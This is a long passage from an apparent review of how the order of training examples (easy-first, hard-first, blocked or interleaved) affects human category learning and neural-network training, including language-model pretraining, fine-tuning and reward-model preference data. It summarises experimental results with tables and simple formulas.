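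In the second case, participants sorted striped patterns by a combination of stripe width and tilt. A rule using only one feature would correctly classify all of the easy patterns, 80% of the moderate ones and 60% of the hard ones. Spiering and Ashby argued that people who start with easy patterns have little reason to give up such a rule, whereas people who start with hard patterns soon notice that it fails. A reward model could similarly come to rely on length if length alone ranks the early, easy pairs correctly.

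Edmunds, Wills and Milton (2017) did not reproduce this result in four experiments with 176 students, reported in *Initial training with difficult items does not facilitate category learning*. In each experiment, one group started with easy patterns and the other with hard patterns, and then both groups sorted the same items. The hard-first group had been ahead by about 14 percentage points at that stage of the original experiment. In the new experiments, the easy-first group was ahead by between 0.9 and 3.5 points, and the difference was never significant. The data were at least eleven times as likely if starting difficulty had no effect as if it had an effect like the original one.

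Only the last of the four ran the full sequence, so both groups had practiced on the same patterns before the final test. On that test, the hard-first group was ahead by 4.9 points, compared with about 15 in the original, and the statistical evidence supported neither an effect nor the absence of one. The hard-first group had also just finished a block of easy patterns, which may have helped as much as the hard start.

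Edmunds and colleagues conclude that the original finding was probably a false positive and point to a possible cause. In the original procedure, a low tone meant "correct" and a high tone meant "wrong". With this feedback, a few of their own participants learned the categories but pressed the wrong keys throughout. Putting three such people back into the analysis of the first experiment produced a pattern like the original, although it was not significant.

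*The easy-to-hard training advantage with real-world medical images* (Roads, Xu and colleagues, 2018) compared easy-to-hard with hard-to-easy training for telling melanoma from harmless skin lesions. An image counted as easy if people judged it similar to others with the same diagnosis. Sixty-two students practiced on 96 images, four times each, in one of the two orders, and then took a test on 48 new images. Both groups improved, with no significant difference between them. The researchers had chosen the sample size to detect a large effect, so they could have missed a modest one.

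Midway through practice, when both groups were working on the same medium images, the easy-first group was ahead by 1.15 standard deviations. But until then one group had practiced only on easy images and the other only on hard ones, so the comparison can't separate the effect of order from the effect of which images each group had seen. Two weeks later, overall retention did not differ significantly between the groups. The easy-first group had forgotten less about easy and medium images, though not about hard ones.

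| Experiment | Orders compared | Items in the final test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pashler and Mozer, tones and lines | Easy to hard; hard only | Same tones or lines as the hard-only practice | No significant difference |
| Pashler and Mozer, demons with unknown rule | Easy to hard; hard only | New | Easy-first ahead by 20 and 31 points |
| Spiering and Ashby, rule hard to describe | Easy to hard; hard to easy; random | Practiced | Hard-first best |
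| Edmunds and colleagues, full sequence | Easy to hard; hard to easy | Practiced | Hard-first ahead by 4.9 points, inconclusive |
| Roads and colleagues | Easy to hard; hard to easy | New | No significant difference |

Of these researchers, only Spiering and Ashby compared easy-first training with random order, and they report no advantage for easy-first training in either experiment. The closest result to an advantage over random order comes from a mammogram study by Hornsby and Love, which Roads and colleagues describe. People who practiced only on typical, easy mammograms did better on new easy and medium ones than people who practiced on a random mixture of all difficulties. Neither group learned to classify hard ones. This result again concerns the composition of the training material rather than its order, since the first group never practiced on harder images.

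So easy examples can help people when the relevant feature is hidden among others, but there is little sign here that putting them first works better than mixing them in. Hughes and Thomas (2021), in *Visual category learning*, similarly say that no training technique is always superior.

### Two gardens

The comparison between people and machines is more direct for blocked training, because Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues (2018) gave both the same task in *Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines*. About 200 adults decided which trees to plant in two virtual gardens. How leafy a tree was determined whether it would grow in one garden, and how branchy it was determined whether it would grow in the other. Nobody told the participants this, so they had to learn it from how each tree they planted grew and the points they won or lost.

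Everyone had 200 practice trials in each garden. One group finished one garden before starting the other. Another switched gardens every 20 trials, a third every 2 trials, and a fourth at random. The final test used new trees, gave no feedback and mixed the gardens at random, which should have suited the fourth group.

The group with the longest blocks did best, beating the randomly interleaved group by 0.47 standard deviations. That puts its average member at about the 68th percentile of the interleaved group. It did better even on trials where the garden had just changed, although its members had experienced only one such change during practice.

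People's mistakes suggest why blocking helped. Those who had practiced in long blocks tended to use two separate rules, one per garden, while those who had interleaved practice more often used a compromise that counted both leafiness and branchiness in both gardens. Blocking helped most when people already grouped the trees by these two features before practice, as measured by their judgments of how similar the trees were. Presumably, they only had to connect each garden with a feature they already noticed.

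A standard deep network trained on the tree images did the opposite. After a long block in one garden, training in the second overwrote what the network had learned in the first, which is known as catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Task Learning in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, the abstract of an Oxford talk on such experiments, reports that networks learned both tasks only with interleaved training. Forgetting happens because both tasks use the same weights, and the second block contains no examples from the first garden, whose errors would push the weights back. Flesch and colleagues traced most of the interference to the network's deeper layers.

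The researchers then pretrained a network on unlabelled trees so that it represented leafiness and branchiness before learning either rule. This reduced the forgetting but did not eliminate it. Flesch, Saxe and Summerfield (2023), in *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents*, propose that brains may also keep the information for different tasks in separate neural codes, and that mixing learning with and without labels could help create that separation. Reward models are converted language models, so they also start with useful representations and may forget less than a network that starts from random weights.

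The human result seems to contradict the advantage of interleaving in painting and mathematics, which may be because the blocks were different. Every picture in a painting block had the same answer, while each block in the gardening game mixed trees to plant with trees to reject and kept the rule constant. Blocked preference data is more like the gardening game, since every pair contains a chosen and a rejected response.

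Similarity may also affect interleaving differently for rules than for categories. Brunmair and Richter found that interleaving helps most when categories resemble one another. In *Impact of Task Similarity and Training Regimes on Cognitive Transfer and Interference*, Menghi, Vigano' and colleagues (2025) trained people on a spatial and a conceptual task. Interleaving led to worse performance when the two tasks shared an underlying structure than when their structures differed.

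### Learning in the prompt and learning in the weights

Networks don't always do worse with blocked examples. In in-context learning, a language model learns a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Given "strawberry → red, banana → yellow", it can complete "plum →". *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2025) compares how order affects in-context learning and ordinary training, which changes the weights.

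In one experiment, people sort lines into two categories by length and angle. They do better with blocked examples when a simple rule separates the categories, such as "short lines are A" (an advantage of 0.47 standard deviations), and better with interleaved examples when the rule combines both features (0.33). The version adapted for networks had 64 items. The network learned from 16 items of each category, presented either one category at a time or in random order, and was tested on the remaining 32.

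A network that could learn only by updating its weights did better with interleaved examples under both kinds of rule. In the blocked condition, its accuracy on the first category collapsed while it trained on the second. This happened even with a simple rule, which protects people from such a collapse.

The researchers then trained a network to learn from examples in its input, using many small tasks with simple rules. When they froze its weights and gave it new tasks, it did better with blocked examples, as people do. This was partly by design, because all of its training tasks had presented their examples in blocks. But Russin and colleagues also found a blocking advantage in existing language models, which had not had this special training.

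Finally, they let one network learn from its input and through weight updates at the same time, and it reproduced the whole human pattern. An earlier version of the work, *Curriculum Effects and Compositionality Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2024), explains how. With a simple rule and blocked examples, the network solved the task from its input almost immediately. It made few errors, so its weights hardly changed and there was little to overwrite. When the rule combined both features, learning from the input failed. The errors led to large weight updates, and with blocked examples, training on each category overwrote what the network had learned about the other.

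A second task tested whether learners could combine what they had learned. People learned where colored animals belonged on a grid, with color determining one coordinate and the kind of animal the other. They studied 9 of the 25 combinations and then had to place the other 16. With blocked examples, 47 of 58 people (81%) could place the new combinations, compared with 36 of 60 (60%) with interleaved examples. A network that learned only through weight updates retained the studied animals' positions better after interleaved training, but it placed new combinations poorly after training in either order.

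Reward-model training is learning through the weights, so the model cannot look back over earlier pairs and infer a rule, as a person or a prompted language model might. That makes several human findings doubtful as guides to ordering preference data:

- **The advantage of blocks for simple rules.** It appeared in people and in learning from the prompt, and reversed when the same kind of task had to be learned through the weights.
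- **The benefit of fading.** Students lost it when they were told which feature mattered, so it seems to depend largely on conscious discovery. Exaggerated examples could still help a network through larger updates to the relevant weight, but this gives no clear reason to put them first.
- **The benefit of starting with hard items.** Even if it is real, the proposed explanation is that people abandon a simple rule on purpose when it fails. A network has no separate stage of testing and rejecting rules.

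Interleaving helped both people and networks, but probably for different reasons. People may compare neighboring paintings or practice choosing a method, while a network benefits because mixed examples keep correcting the same weights. The human experiments therefore add little support for interleaving reward-model data beyond what network experiments can provide.

The size of the effect may not carry over either. Each block in the line-sorting task had only one correct answer, so a network could lower its loss by always giving that answer. A reward model has no equivalent shortcut, because its loss depends only on margins. Forgetting in preference data requires a more specific cause, such as a feature that is good in one block and bad in the next.

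### Spacing and replay in networks

Spaced practice helps people remember, and an error-driven update rule can produce a similar-looking effect. In the two-pair example, the easy pair has a feature difference of (1, 1). With a step size of 1, the first update raises its margin from 0 to 1. An immediate repeat has a gradient weight of 0.27 because the model already ranks the pair correctly. If updates on other pairs first lower the margin to 0.2, the gradient weight is 0.45 and the repeat has a larger effect.

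Suppose that the other pairs always lower the margin by 0.8 in total. The final margin then depends on when the two showings come.

| Schedule | Final margin |
|---|---|
| Pair twice, then the others | 0.74 |
| Pair once, the others, pair again | 1.10 |
| The others, then pair twice | 1.30 |

Spacing out the two showings of a pair works better than putting both at the start, but putting both at the end works better still. The result in this example depends on how recently the model trained on the pair, and the gap itself doesn't help. In people, the gap may help by forcing recall, which has no counterpart in a gradient update.

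The usual training schedule also leaves little room to add spacing. In a single pass, each pair appears once, so there is no gap between repetitions to adjust, and shuffling already spreads out similar pairs. With two passes, the average gap between a pair's first and second showing equals the number of pairs in the dataset. No schedule that shows each pair twice can have a longer average gap, because all the first showings already fall in the first half of training and all the second showings in the second half.

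Engineers use experience replay to prevent forgetting by storing old examples and mixing them into a network's training on new ones. *Continual deep reinforcement learning with task-agnostic policy distillation* lists replay as one of three main approaches to forgetting, along with limiting how freely a network's weights can change and altering its architecture for each new task. Flesch and colleagues discuss a theory that the hippocampus does something similar by mixing recalled memories into current experience. They also note that replay can speed up learning in video games, where a network may pursue one objective for a long time before the task changes.

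Replay works by breaking up blocks, so its success supports mixing old and new material more than it supports any particular gap between repetitions. It also changes the makeup of the training data, because the model trains on the stored examples more than once. A developer who has all the preference pairs at the start can get the same mixing by shuffling them, without repeating any. Replay is more useful when new pairs arrive after the reward model has finished training on the old ones.

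## Easy-first, hard-first and random order in image and language models

Machine-learning research on easy-to-hard order usually starts from *Curriculum Learning*, a 2009 paper by Yoshua Bengio and three co-authors. The paper found that networks did better with easy examples first than with hard ones first. In 1993, Jeffrey Elman had already written about "the importance of starting small" when training networks on language.

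Later results conflicted. In 2019, Guy Hacohen and Daphna Weinshall also found that hard-first training did worse, but three machine translation studies from 2017 to 2019 found that it could match or beat easy-first training. Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur trained more than 25,000 image classifiers to find out when order matters (*When Do Curricula Work?*, 2020). They wrote that curricula were already standard for large text models such as GPT-3, although GPT-3's developers had drawn on their sources of text in unequal proportions, which affects the composition of the training data rather than its order.

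### Scoring and pacing functions

Wu and colleagues split a curriculum into three parts. A scoring function scores each example by difficulty. A pacing function sets how many examples are available at each point in training. The order determines whether those are the easiest examples, the hardest or a random selection. The training program then draws random batches from the available examples.

Their main score was the c-score, which measures how reliably networks classify an image after training only on other images. They estimated it by training networks on three quarters of the data and scoring the remaining quarter, much as Gao and colleagues did with preference pairs.

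Each pacing function is defined by its shape, such as a straight line or a sudden step, the share of the data available at the start, and the point in training when the full dataset becomes available. Combining six shapes, five starting shares and six such points gives 180 pacing functions. With one step function, for example, the model trains on a fifth of the data for the first 80% of the run and on all of it after that.

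Such a schedule changes how often each image is used as well as the order. In a run equal in length to 100 passes through the data, the step function that starts with the easiest fifth of the images uses each of them about 420 times and every other image about 20 times. An improvement could therefore come from training on easy images early, training on them often, or starting with a small dataset.

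The random-order control tests whether the growing dataset alone explains the improvement. It uses the same pacing function, so the dataset grows in the same way, but the images that come first are chosen at random. If the control beats ordinary shuffled training as clearly as the easy-first curriculum does, difficulty is irrelevant. If easy-first training beats the control, difficulty matters, but the comparison can't show whether easy images help because they come early or because they come up more often.

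The program also kept the classes balanced as the dataset grew, so it sorted examples by difficulty within each class. The equivalent for preference data is to sort by difficulty while interleaving the kinds of data, which avoids the accidental blocks of one kind that a plain sort can cause.

### Standard, short and noisy training

Wu and colleagues first trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, for the equivalent of 100 passes through the data. They tried all 180 pacing functions with each of the three orders and repeated every combination with three random seeds.

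Many of the 540 combinations beat the average of ordinary training, but this is weak evidence that they help, because the best of 180 equally good settings would score about 2.7 standard deviations above the average by luck. The researchers therefore also ran ordinary training 540 times, split the runs into 180 groups of three and used the best group as the baseline. No order or pacing function beat this baseline by a statistically significant amount, and the best average on CIFAR-10 came from a random order.

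Shorter training changed the results. With the equivalent of five passes through the data or one, easy-first training beat ordinary training and hard-first training did not. Its advantage was larger at one pass than at five. At one pass, the random-order control also consistently beat ordinary training, so part of the improvement came from using a smaller dataset. Many of the best schedules at this budget used a small set of images for much of the run, which means the network did better by repeating some images than by going through all of them once.

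Easy-first training also clearly performed best when the researchers scrambled the labels of 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the CIFAR-100 images. A mislabeled image tends to get a high difficulty score, because networks trained on other images predict its true class. At 20% and 60% noise, the best schedules kept the mislabeled images out for the whole run. At 40%, none of the 180 schedules could do this, because none started with 60% of the data. The benefit at 20% and 60% therefore came from filtering, and is little evidence of what would happen if the mislabeled images were included at the end of training.

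The same pattern held on two larger sets of food photographs, one of which had naturally noisy labels, although the experiments on the noisy set used only one seed. Overall, Wu and colleagues found no setting in which hard-first training was the best choice.

### The implicit curriculum

Networks learn some examples before others even when the data are shuffled. Wu and colleagues call this order the implicit curriculum. To measure it, they recorded the point after which a network classified each CIFAR-10 image correctly for the rest of training, and compared 142 combinations of architecture and training method. Networks of the same family learned the images in much the same order. The order was more similar among convolutional networks than between convolutional and fully connected ones.

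Different difficulty scores also mostly agreed. The exception was one network's training loss after 180 passes, which had almost no correlation with the other scores. By then the network had probably memorized the training set, so even hard images had a loss near zero.

The order in which a network learns examples, called the implicit curriculum, can change with the order of the training data. Hard-first training made networks learn difficult images sooner. Easy-first training left the learning order about the same, which may explain why it helped so little. Even in a shuffled run, the updates shift from easy examples to hard ones, because examples the network gets right produce small updates and the remaining mistakes come to dominate.

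The loss used for reward models works the same way, and Gao and colleagues found a consistent learning order for preference pairs. Shuffled preference data should therefore have an implicit curriculum too, at least over several passes. In a single pass, the model does not train again on the hard pairs that came up early.

### When order leaves a lasting trace

Theory helps to explain why order matters more in short training than in long training. In *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks*, Saglietti, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe (2021) analyzed a task adapted from the 2009 paper that is simple enough to solve mathematically. A fixed "teacher" network labels random examples using only half of each example's features, and a "student" network learns from the labels. The irrelevant features are zero in easy examples and random noise in hard ones.

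The student's accuracy on new examples is

accuracy = 1/2 + (1/π) arcsin( R / √(T(Q_r + ΔQ_i)) ).

Here R is the overlap between the student's weights and the teacher's, T is the squared size of the teacher's weights, and Q_r and Q_i are the squared sizes of the student's weights on relevant and irrelevant inputs. Δ is the variance of the noise, which is 0 for easy examples and 1 for hard ones. If the student has learned the relevant weights perfectly but its irrelevant weights are equally large, it gets 100% on easy examples and 75% on hard ones. To do well on hard examples, it must also learn to ignore the irrelevant inputs.

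Each update is proportional to the input, so an input of zero leaves its weight unchanged. Easy examples have zeros for the irrelevant inputs and therefore train the relevant weights without adding noise to the others. When training moves on to hard examples, the student already gets many of them right, so its updates are smaller and add less noise.

If the student uses each example once, easy-first order is usually best, followed by shuffled and then hard-first order. Easy-first order mainly speeds up learning, and the differences in final accuracy are modest. However, hard-first order does best when there is little data and few of the examples are easy, and in a wider range of cases when the student starts with large random weights. Sorting does not help if every input is relevant.

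If the student instead trains on the easy examples until it stops improving, and then on the hard ones until it stops improving again, its final weights depend only on the hard examples. This is because the loss in this version of the task is convex, meaning that it has a single lowest point, which the student reaches from any starting weights. The two-pair reward model behaved similarly over many passes.

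Saglietti and colleagues could make the benefit last by adding a penalty for moving away from the weights reached at the end of the easy phase:

(γ/2) ‖W₂ − W₁‖²,

where W₁ and W₂ are the weights in the easy and hard phases and γ sets the strength of the penalty. With this term, easy-first training nearly always gave the highest final accuracy, followed by hard-first and then ordinary training. It also helped in a test with photographs, where the network had to classify the left of two images and ignore the right. But the penalty changes the training method as well as the order, and standard reward-model training has no such term.

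The loss of a deep network is not convex, so the order of training examples can in principle determine which solution it reaches. *Tilting the Odds at the Lottery* (Sarao Mannelli, Ivashynka and colleagues, 2024) studied a task with four clusters of points, two in each class, hidden among many irrelevant dimensions. A network needs at least four hidden units to solve it, one for each cluster. If two units settle on the same cluster early, a small network may never solve the task.

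The network trained on 10,000 examples. In one version, 1,000 examples with an exaggerated signal came first, in another they were mixed in at random, and a third had none. Pashler and Mozer's experiments with cartoon demons did not include the random mixture. With a moderate amount of noise, putting the exaggerated examples first did better than mixing them in. With very little noise, this order left slightly more clusters uncovered, because a strong early signal fixed the units in place too soon. With too much noise, every version failed.

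The advantage shrank as the researchers added hidden units. A larger network is more likely to start with some unit near each cluster, so it depends less on the order of the training examples. They saw a similar decline in image classifiers trained on clothing images with added noise, where the benefit of easy-first training grew until the layers were 100 units wide and then fell. The easy-first runs also lowered the learning rate between the two stages, however, so order may not account for the whole benefit. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues conjecture that networks with many more parameters than a task requires generally gain little from a curriculum. They acknowledge that some very large language models do seem to benefit, perhaps because the tasks are hard even for models of that size.

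### Pretraining language models in sorted order

Language-model pretraining is a better test of the effect of order alone, because developers usually go through the data once. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained Pythia models on 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from The Pile, a large public text collection. Models of the same size saw the same passages once, with the same training settings, and only the order differed. Unlike in the image experiments, no examples were repeated more often than others.

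They compared random order with sorting passages by one of three scores: the age at which people typically learn the words, how common the words are, or how varied the verbs are. All three scores rose with the models' loss on a passage, with correlations of 0.62, 0.73 and 0.76, though none measures difficulty directly.

Order mattered most in small models. Under random order, the loss of models with up to 160 million parameters fell and then rose again late in training, while a few directions came to dominate the output layer. The sorted orders largely avoided this. The problem appeared only in long runs; after 10 to 60 billion tokens, the orders still looked similar. The differences were smaller at 410 million parameters, and a comparison of two orders at 1 billion parameters also found only small differences. This fits the theory that larger networks gain less from sorting.

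Even in small models, sorting improved some grammar test scores and lowered others. Sorting by verb variety raised accuracy on one kind of question by about 9 points on average, but gave no benefit at 410 million parameters. Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on phrases such as "at most" by about 14 points.

Elgaar and Amiri also reversed the verb-variety order in a small model. This removed the late advantage in accuracy, but the output layer still deteriorated less than under random order. This suggests that part of the benefit came from a gradual progression in either direction.

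Sorting by frequency also roughly grouped the text by source, placing much of the computer code early, medical abstracts near the middle and general web pages late. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of ordering by difficulty from the effect of ordering by source.

### Fine-tuning for mathematics and code

Evidence from fine-tuning is noisier. In *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three language models for three passes over 20,000 mathematics problems. They sorted the problems by ten measures, including the number of reasoning steps and the model's own confidence, and trained on each ordering both easy-first and hard-first. They tested the models on five sets of 512 problems.

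Neither easy-first nor hard-first order was best overall. With data sorted by number of reasoning steps, Llama 3.1 8B scored 70.9% on grade-school word problems when the longest solutions came first, 62.5% when the data was shuffled, and 60.4% when the shortest came first. On harder competition problems, Gemma 3 4B did best with the shortest solutions first, scoring 25.8%, compared with 21.7% for shuffled data and 19.5% with the longest first.

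These differences are too large to come from the choice of test problems alone, since a score of 60% on 512 problems has a standard error of about 2 points. They could still come from chance variation in training, because the study gives only one shuffled result for each model and reports no repeats with other seeds. For Mistral 7B, 18 of the 20 sorted runs beat the shuffled run on one set of simple problems, and 19 of 20 did worse than it on the competition problems, with easy-first and hard-first runs mostly differing from it in the same direction. Sorting in either order may have a real effect, or the one shuffled run may have been unusual.

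Jia and colleagues suggest that the best direction depends on the model and the task, but their evidence for a rule is weak. They link harder tasks to reverse order in their introduction but to forward order in their results for problem difficulty. Forward order also runs from low to high values of the measure, which doesn't always mean from easy to hard. When they sort by confidence, it starts with the problems on which the model is least confident. The tables may also contain an error, because Mistral 7B has identical scores on all five tests under two different sorts.

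A smaller experiment suggests that order may affect the reliability of training more than its best result. Vijayakumar, Timofte and Ignatov (2026), in *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis*, fine-tuned a language model to write programs that define image classifiers. The curriculum began with reference programs that closely resembled one another and moved on to more varied ones. They compared it with a random order of the same five stages. Their score multiplied the share of working programs by the accuracy of the best one.

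The random order matched or exceeded the curriculum's best score in four of the five stages. It was less stable in one stage, where a batch of 15 programs contained none that worked and the average score was 0.14, versus the curriculum's 0.22. The averages in the other four stages differed by less than 0.05, which Vijayakumar and colleagues regard as noise. The failed batch is not strong evidence either, because at that stage's average success rate of roughly 15%, about one batch in eleven would contain no working program by chance. The experiment tested only one random order, and the model trained on programs it had written itself, so changing the order also changed the training data.

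### Starting with the least familiar text

The largest reported effect of order in a recent language model favors a kind of hard-first training. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes SU-01, a 30-billion-parameter model that reached the gold-medal standard on problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Its training began with fine-tuning on long solutions written by a stronger model. In a preliminary experiment with a different data mixture, the researchers compared three orders of such solutions.

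They sorted by perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token).

A perplexity of 5 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. The researchers computed perplexity with the model before fine-tuning it, and repeated the same order in each pass. AnswerBench and AMO-Bench in the table are sets of competition problems with answers that a program can check.

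| Order | AnswerBench | AMO-Bench | Answers cut off at the length limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 69.3 | 41.3 | – |
| Highest perplexity first | 55.8 | 40.0 | 0.3% and 0.0% |
| Random | 39.5 | 31.0 | 7.3% and 8.0% |
| Lowest perplexity first | 24.3 | 15.0 | not given |

The gap between highest-first and random order on AnswerBench is 16 points, and the gap between the two sorted orders is almost 32. Answers that ran on until they were cut off explain only part of this. Even if all such answers under random order had been correct, the random-order score would have risen by just 7 points. Li and colleagues report no repeats with different seeds, but these gaps are much larger than those in the other language-model studies.

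Perplexity measures how far a solution is from what the model would have written, which does not necessarily reflect how difficult the problem is. A simple calculation written in an unusual style can have a higher perplexity than a hard proof written in the model's own style. The training data for SU-01 also included code, chat and corrections of earlier proofs. If the preliminary mixture was similar, sorting by perplexity may also have grouped examples by type.

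The starting model could already solve many of the test problems, and training in any of the three orders made it worse at them. The experiment therefore measures how much of an existing ability a model keeps after fine-tuning, whereas most curriculum studies measure how well a model learns something new. Li and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar solutions first change how the model reasons, and familiar ones then help it recover. Ending training with text close to the model's own would probably restore its old habits, and ending with unfamiliar text would probably disrupt them.

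The same scores could also mean that the model learned less from the new solutions. Fine-tuning was supposed to teach it to write rigorous proofs, and in the full training of SU-01 it did, while the AnswerBench score fell from 69.2 to 59.8. The comparison of orders includes only final-answer scores, so it can't show whether highest-first order preserved the old ability while teaching the model less about writing proofs.

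Jia and colleagues found a weaker tendency in the opposite direction. Starting with low-perplexity problems did better in 11 of 15 comparisons. But their models had not been trained earlier in reasoning or following instructions, so they had less of those skills to lose. The researchers also measured perplexity on each model's own answers instead of a teacher's. Both results can be right because they are based on different measures of perplexity.

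### Which conditions hold for reward models

Developers usually train reward models for a single pass over the data, so the effects of order have less time to fade than in long training. But the benefit of short curricula in image classifiers came partly from repeating a small set of images, which cannot happen if each preference pair appears only once. The Pythia experiment is a closer match to reward model training, and the differences between orders were small in its larger models. Even so, a faster start could help if the reward model is still improving when the data run out.

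Preference data contain noisy labels, as Wang and colleagues found in their dialogue dataset. The image experiments support removing mislabeled examples, but not moving them to the end of training, which may even be harmful. A pair that contradicts what the model has learned gets a large gradient weight, and no clean pairs follow to correct the mistake. A learning rate that falls toward zero would limit the damage, but it would also reduce what the model learns from hard pairs with correct labels.

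**A pretrained start.** Reward models begin as language models with far more parameters than there are pairs in a typical preference dataset, so according to the theory of large networks, easy-first order should help little. The olympiad experiment suggests that a bad order could also erode what the model already knows. A reward model no longer has to write solutions, so it can lose that ability without harm as long as it keeps the internal features that distinguish good responses from bad ones. The risk is more direct in DPO, where the same model trains on the preference pairs and writes the responses.

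## Skills and preferences trained in blocks or mixed together

Developers often collect preference data one kind at a time and may train on it in the order they collected it, such as all the helpfulness pairs and then all the safety pairs. The most thorough test of whether training in such blocks matters used mathematics problems instead of preference pairs. In *The Free-Recipe Limit*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) carried out 761 fine-tuning runs on 12 base models, which are language models not yet trained to follow instructions. The models came from three families and had 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

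### When order should not matter

Chen and colleagues begin by imagining a student with two textbooks that never contradict each other. The student can reread them until rereading changes nothing, and never has to forget one thing to make room for another. They argue that under these conditions, finishing one book before opening the other leads to the same result as alternating chapters.

They make the argument precise with a linear model trained by gradient descent. Let δ be the difference between the model's starting weights and the correct ones. Training on skill A until the loss stops falling corrects the part of δ that A's problems depend on and leaves the rest alone. If the model then trains on skill B in the same way, its final weights differ from those of a model trained on the mixture by

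blocked − interleaved = P_W (I − P_A) δ.

The factor (I − P_A) keeps only the error that training on A did not correct. P_W then keeps only the part of that error that lies in directions A's problems add to B's. Usually little error remains after both steps, because training on A has already corrected most of what A's problems involve. The difference is exactly zero if the two skills depend on separate features, or if one skill's problems cover everything the other's do.

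Partial overlap leaves a gap between blocked and mixed training, as a model with two weights shows. Suppose each weight is too high by 1, A's problems use only the first feature, and B's problems add the two features together. Training on A corrects the first weight, so the errors are (0, 1). The total error on B's problems is now 1, and gradient descent removes it by lowering both weights by a half, which leaves errors of (−0.5, 0.5). The model gets B exactly right but is wrong on A again, even though A and B never disagreed. Training longer on B doesn't fix this, but each further round of A and then B halves the errors, shrinking them toward zero, which is where training on the mixture ends up directly.

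Real fine-tuning is short, and deep networks are not linear. The theory correctly predicted the direction of several effects, but it was wrong every time it predicted where along a scale an effect would appear.

### Interleaving and blocking with equal amounts of data

For each pair of skills A and B, such as algebra and calculus, Chen and colleagues trained a model in five ways: on A alone, on B alone, on A and then B, on B and then A, and on a shuffled mixture. They tested every model on both skills, with 120 new problems per skill and four attempts at each problem. The main comparison covers all six pairs of four topics, with three seeds each, on one 7-billion-parameter model.

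Every skill had 622 training problems. The original data had 962 in algebra and 622 in calculus, so reversing the order would also have changed the length of the final stage. Equalizing the amounts reversed which ordering of the skills worked better.

| Accuracy on | Interleaved minus blocked | t |
|---|---|---|
| The skill that came first in blocked training | +0.0428 | 8.41 |
| The skill that came last in blocked training | +0.0132 | 2.00 |
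| Both skills, summed | +0.0483 | 8.06 |

The t value is the average difference divided by its standard error. Interleaving did better for all six pairs and in 17 of the 18 combinations of pair and seed. The gain of 0.0483 in summed accuracy is about 2.4 percentage points per skill. For comparison, doubling the training data for a single skill raised accuracy on that skill by 4.6 points.

Chen and colleagues attribute 76% of the interleaving advantage to the first skill, which the blocked models partly forgot while training on the second. The 76% is the first skill's share of the two skills' separate gains, which add up to 0.056, slightly more than the measured total.

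Testing only the last skill misses most of this. The researchers had originally planned to compare blocked and interleaved models only on the skill that came last, where the average difference was 0.014, less than the standard error of 0.019. From that comparison, they would have concluded that blocking made no difference.

The experiment doesn't show that a full shuffle is necessary, because Chen and colleagues did not test replaying the first skill's problems, which might have prevented much of the forgetting.

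### Why a search for the best order always finds one

To find out which block should come first, Chen and colleagues compared the summed accuracy of the two blocked orders for each pair of skills. The largest difference was 0.062, in favor of teaching combinatorics before algebra. This exceeded 0.054, the smallest difference they expected three seeds to detect reliably. But when they repeated the procedure twice, the difference was 0.010 in favor of algebra first and then 0.015 in favor of combinatorics first. The direction also changed between runs for one of the other five pairs.

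When many orders are compared, one will always score best, just as some of the 180 pacing functions in the image experiments were bound to look good by luck. If all orders are equally good and chance shifts each score with a standard deviation of σ, the expected gap between the best and worst scores depends only on σ and the number of orders.

| Skills | Possible orders | Expected gap between best and worst |
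|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 2.5σ |
| 4 | 24 | 3.9σ |
| 5 | 120 | 5.1σ |

Searching more orders produces a larger gap even when no order is better than any other. In that case, if someone repeats the whole search with five skills, the same order has only a 1 in 120 chance of winning again. Rerunning the winning order is a much better check than searching more orders.

The effect of order also depends on when training stops. For algebra and combinatorics, Chen and colleagues measured both orders every 13 steps through the second stage. The difference went from 0.112 in favor of algebra first to 0.116 in favor of combinatorics first, then became too small to distinguish from noise. When they compared a short training run with a longer one at a higher learning rate, the better order reversed for four of the six pairs. They suggest that studies of curricula disagree partly because each one measures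 the difference at only one point in training.

### When the sources disagree

The problems in these experiments had agreed answers. To see what happens when sources conflict, Chen and colleagues randomly split one collection of mathematics problems in half. In one version, they wrote the answers as numerals in the first half and as words in the second, so "12" became "twelve". In another, they added 1 to every answer in one half. A control used numerals throughout.

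They then compared shuffled with blocked training on two measures. Capability is the model's accuracy under the first convention plus its accuracy under the second. Allocation is the share of this total that comes from the second convention. The table gives the shuffled result minus the blocked result, with eight seeds per row.

| Training data | Capability | Allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Numerals in both halves (control) | −0.010 | −0.005 |
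| Numerals and words | +0.002 | −0.268 |
| Correct answers and answers plus 1 | −0.005 | −0.443 |
| Numerals and words, with the convention marked in the problem | −0.000 | −0.001 |

Training in blocks had no clear effect on how many problems the models could solve, but it had a large effect on how they wrote the answers, because they mostly adopted the convention they had seen last. This effect disappeared when the problem itself indicated which convention to use. The model no longer had to give two different answers to the same input, so it could learn from the second half without overwriting what it had learned from the first.

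Two further controls suggest that disagreement matters more than difficulty or variety. Spelling out the answers in both halves made the task harder but produced no effect. Combining algebra with physics also produced no effect, although the researchers tried no other pair of different subjects. The disagreement effect was much more robust than the effect of skill order. It reappeared when the researchers rebuilt the dataset twice with new random splits, and again in a second family of models.

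Training in blocks had little effect unless the blocks were very long. In the version with the altered answers, the second convention's share was 0.41 after a full shuffle. It stayed between 0.41 and 0.45 when the researchers alternated blocks of the two conventions, even as they made the blocks 27 times longer. The share rose to 0.49 when each pass through the data had one unbroken block per convention, and to 0.87 when all training on one convention came before the other. A developer who wants to avoid this effect may therefore need to mix the data only roughly.

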